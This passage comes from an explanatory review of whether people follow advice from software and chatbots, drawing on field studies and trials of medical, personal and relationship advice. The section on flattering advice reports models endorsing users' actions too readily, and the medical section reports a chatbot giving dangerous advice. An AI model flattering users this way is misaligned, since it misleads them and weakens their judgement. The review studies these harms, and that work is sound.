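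An experimenter can also test dangerous combinations of followed and ignored advice. For instance, the experimenter could add students that ignore one suggestion in ten to the Pac-Man experiments, and count how often a ghost catches them just after they have followed one suggestion and ignored the next. That would show whether the mountain-pass problem is common in a task that wasn't designed to produce it.

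But the answer would hold only for students that respond to advice as the experimenter chose. Torrey and Taylor made their students obey, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues lowered obedience on a fixed schedule, and Dagenais and David wrote the advice directly into the policy. The language models are an exception, since nobody set the probability that they would follow a suggestion. On the tax task, they followed bad advice often enough to do worse than they did alone. Before an experimenter can simulate people, she must know how often they would follow bad advice and whether their lapses would be scattered or all-or-nothing.

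## Trials and field evidence with people as students

People follow advice far more often in some settings than in others. Merchants at one retailer accepted fewer than 30% of a program's recommendations, while packers in one company's warehouses accepted about 94%. For advice to keep people out of harm, they have to follow good suggestions and reject bad ones, so a high acceptance rate isn't good in itself. Testing whether people reject bad advice is much harder, because researchers can't ethically give them advice that might injure them.

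### Merchants, packers and salespeople

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A program made recommendations from the company's data, and merchants could replace them with their own decisions. Business researchers call this "overriding" the program, but the program couldn't stop the merchants, so they were students rejecting advice. They rejected 71.24% of the recommendations, according to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, and Kesavan and Kushwaha found that this cut profitability by 5.77%. Some of the recommendations the merchants accepted may have matched their own habits, so their adherence level was at most about 0.29.

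The average combines two opposite effects. The merchants' changes raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining products. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that the merchants had an advantage with newer products because the program had little sales history to work from. But the merchants also rejected the program's advice on mature and declining products, where they had no such advantage.

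In the warehouses of Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer, a program selects a box for each order and shows workers how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the worker had information that the program lacked, for instance that a coat would fold into a smaller box. In other cases the worker took a larger box because the plan was too awkward to carry out exactly, or because they preferred not to try.

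Sun and colleagues built a program that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and changes the recommendation for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old program or the new one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

This is direct evidence that a teacher can help by fitting her advice to what the student will do, as the adherence-aware decision process recommends. The advice helped even though most of the departures she predicted never happened. Under the old program, workers used larger boxes for only about 30% of the targeted packages. A wrong prediction here wastes only some cardboard or a few seconds, so the result doesn't show that such a rough model of the student would be good enough near a harmful state.

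A related approach is to recommend small improvements instead of the ideal behavior. Bastani and colleagues (2021), reviewed by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, assumed that people accept small changes to their habits more readily than large ones. They designed a program that looks for the most useful small changes, and a controlled experiment supported the idea.

*Automating the B2B Salesperson* tests a teacher built entirely from the student's own behaviour. At a company that sells aluminium to other businesses, a program learned each salesperson's pricing habits from past sales. For each new quote, it showed the salesperson the price those habits implied, which he could use or ignore. Profits on these quotes were 11% higher than in a control group. The program had less information about the customer than the salesperson did, but it applied his habits more consistently. This method can correct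 only mistakes that a salesperson makes inconsistently. If he always undercharges a certain kind of customer, the program will learn to recommend the same low prices.

### Why people reject good advice

Adherence can be low with human advisers too. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization estimate that patients with chronic illnesses may follow their long-term treatment only half the time. Their paper's review of field studies suggests several reasons people reject a computer program's advice.

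People may also depart from a program's advice because their aims differ, not just because they have better information. A packer may take a larger box to save himself effort, although it costs the company money. Doctors in one study grouped similar tasks together, which spares them the effort of switching but may make them less productive in the long run. People may also prefer human judgement to a program's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In one experiment, letting people adjust the program's answer made them more willing to use it.

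A student may also keep rejecting good advice because he never finds out that it was good. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) studied this mathematically, using the example of a program that advises a doctor on whether to do a biopsy. The doctor learns whether the program was right about the disease only if he does the biopsy. The paper shows that even a rational doctor may never discover how reliable the program is, and may reject some of its advice indefinitely.

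### Medical advice from chatbots

A patient who stays at home with meningitis may not recover. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

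About three-quarters of the participants had to consult one of three language models. The rest, a control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the whole description, but mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation with a participant.

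| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full case | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right response, given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did worse than the models alone. Fewer than 34.5% of their answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right response. The control group chose the right response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

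Part of the loss came before the models gave any advice, because a chatbot has only the information the person types. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

The rest of the loss occurred after the models gave their advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their final answers. So about half of the participants who received a useful suggestion didn't use it.

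Participants were also poor at separating good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%. These participants had the freedom to refuse that De Peuter and Kaski count on to make advice safer, and they rejected many suggestions, but the conditions they kept were only slightly more likely to be relevant than those the models had mentioned.

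Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room, which could be fatal for a real patient. Neither could have known that a small change in wording would change the advice so much. Participants in all four groups also tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the chatbots didn't significantly change this.

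Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, choosing the right response 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose the wrong one. Their results only weakly predicted which cases people would respond to correctly, and did not predict which conditions people would recognise. An experimenter who relied on the simulations might have concluded that the chatbots were ready for use.

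The cases were imaginary, so nobody was in pain or afraid, and real patients may describe their symptoms better or worse than these participants did. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better when tested alone, but consider it unclear whether people using them would benefit, since so much went wrong in the conversations.

### Whether people act on personal advice

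The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested AI advice on people's own problems. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and a ninth, the control, discussed hobbies and interests. The eight groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions emphasised safety, whether they called for specific actions, and whether they included personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

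Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. Personal information raised the figure slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and neither of the other two features made a reliable difference.

These figures may overstate adherence. People may misremember what they did or give the answer they think the researchers want, and someone the chatbot advises to take up running may have been about to do so anyway. The control group received advice about hobbies, so the comparison shows that people follow advice about personal problems more often than advice about hobbies, but not how many would have done the same things without any advice.

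A yes-or-no report also can't show whether people who lapse ignore some of the advice or all of it. Someone who changes his medicine as advised but skips the follow-up blood test may still say that he followed the advice.

Luettgau and colleagues used language models to rate each piece of advice on how serious its consequences were, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much time it would take. They found no difference in adherence between low-stakes and high-stakes advice. Even when the stakes were high, participants reported following the advice more than 60% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues see a risk that people misjudge what AI can be trusted with.

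That concern is reasonable, but the trial couldn't test it, because a second program screened every response and replaced those that looked harmful. Following high-stakes advice may have been sensible when the advice that looked harmful had already been replaced. Without that screening, if people followed 60% of high-stakes suggestions whatever their quality, their freedom to refuse would prevent only 40% of the harm that bad suggestions would do to someone who always obeyed.

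Harmful advice was rare even before screening. The researchers reviewed the responses the program had flagged and judged 0.09% of all responses potentially harmful. Without screening, 22 participants, or just under 1%, would have received at least one. These counts exclude any harmful responses the program failed to flag.

### Whether they end up better off

The advice didn't improve well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the groups didn't differ. Personal information improved the later result slightly, but it was still no better than the control group's.

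Participants who followed the advice did improve more than those who ignored it. But this was just as true of people who had received advice about hobbies, so the advice may have had little to do with the difference. Luettgau and colleagues point out that people who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better.

Around 6% to 8% of people in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the second session, and the share was much the same in the control group. This is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. If personal advice permanently harmed one person in 1,000, we would expect about two cases among the roughly 2,000 people who received it, with about a one in eight chance of seeing none.

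### Five days of conversations

Results from a single conversation may also not hold when people ask the same chatbot for advice every day. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of a questionnaire they had filled in.

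In all three groups, participants' reported willingness to follow the advice rose slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations a day. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Good results are a sound reason to trust an adviser more, but it usually takes longer than a day to find out whether advice about a strained friendship or a difficult relative was right, so the participants' growing trust may have come from familiarity.

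On the first day, the two groups with personalised chatbots were less willing to follow the advice than the group without one, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. This seems to contradict Luettgau and colleagues, who found that personal information made people slightly more likely to act. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them from the start. But one of the two groups had a chatbot that drew on earlier conversations, and on the first day there were none, so the different instructions given to the chatbots may explain the result. Akbulut and colleagues also measured how willing participants said they were just after a conversation, while Luettgau and colleagues measured what participants reported weeks later that they had done.

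Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would accept plainly bad suggestions. After the last conversation, participants had to think of new uses for a household object with help from an AI, which included some impossible uses among its suggestions. The researchers let participants believe that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Neither kind of personalisation made people accept significantly more of the impossible suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot remembered them accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average.

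This test compares one kind of chatbot with another, so it can't show whether five days of advice made all the participants less critical. It is also an easy test, since most people can see for themselves that a suggested use is impossible, while a patient can't check a diagnosis that way.

Some evidence suggests that people notice bad reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor justifications. A student who pays attention to reasons can reject advice that he couldn't otherwise judge, but this doesn't protect him from wrong advice with a convincing explanation.

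A second opinion can also protect people from a chatbot's mistakes. By the end of the five-day trial, however, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking people than they were at the start; the exception was the group whose chatbot used the questionnaire. If this change lasts, people may seek fewer second opinions.

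### Advice that flatters

Advice can also harm a student by encouraging him to carry on as he is. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users too readily. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had said yes to every post in the test, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

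They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot that either flattered them or didn't. Participants then rated how right they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table gives the effect of flattery compared with the other kind of reply.

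| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style (804 people) | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live conversation (800 people) | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but it was still clear. A friendlier style did not significantly change the effect. Labeling the reply as coming from an AI did not either, so warning people where the advice comes from may not help much.

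Everyone received one of the two kinds of reply. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, and the results don't show that flattery is worse than no advice. The researchers also measured people's intentions shortly after the reply, not whether they later apologised or lost friendships.

Whether the flattery did harm also depends on whose standard applies. In the imagined quarrels, the forum had judged the participant in the wrong. In the real ones, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The participants themselves rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more inclined to use it again. A student who can choose between teachers may therefore choose the one who never corrects him, and Cheng and colleagues warn that companies have little reason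 to fix a fault their customers like.

The right to refuse advice also protects people less when the advice is flattering, because such advice agrees with their own judgement. Flattery may even make them more willing to follow other suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to report following a chatbot's advice when the chatbot had flattered them more. The researchers did not vary the flattery experimentally, so something else may explain the result, such as how some people talk to chatbots.

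### What records of conversations can show

Companies that run chatbots have records of far more conversations than any of these trials produced. But those records contain only what the person and the chatbot wrote, not what the person did next or would have done without the advice. The trials collected both conversations and later answers, so they give some idea of how misleading the conversation records alone could be.

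Someone who read only the conversations in the medical trial would have thought the chatbots much more successful than the participants' answers showed. Asking people how they feel afterwards isn't enough either, unless there is a comparison group. If a company surveyed a million users and found that 7% had become more depressed or anxious, the chatbot would appear to have harmed 70,000 people. But in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about the same share of people got worse after talking about their hobbies. A company that surveyed only the people who had followed its chatbot's advice would find that they felt better, and might wrongly credit the advice.

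The same problem affects any count of conversations in which people seem distressed. The count is the same whether distress led someone to the chatbot or the chatbot caused the distress. If the person never comes back, they may have recovered, found help elsewhere or died.

Records are much better evidence of what the chatbot advises. Using such records, Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and showed, without any follow-up, that the models side with users more often than people do. The rate of harmful advice still depends on whether it is measured per person or per response. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the share of participants who would have received potentially harmful advice was about ten times the share of responses that contained it. If a million people each had one such conversation without screening, about 9,600 would receive potentially harmful advice, but the records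 wouldn't show how many followed it.

For the most serious cases, records of past conversations may still be the best evidence, because researchers can't assign people in crisis to receive bad advice. Luettgau and colleagues note that the gravest allegations against chatbots, including some that involve psychosis and suicide, concern people who are in crisis or who use chatbots intensively. The team chose not to study such use, partly for ethical reasons.

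A company could learn more by randomly giving users one of two versions of a chatbot and following up both groups, provided it had good reason to think both versions were safe. Alibaba ran its experiment this way, with real orders and workers, but it could see which box each worker used. A chatbot company would have to ask its users what they did, and those harmed most might be unable to answer.
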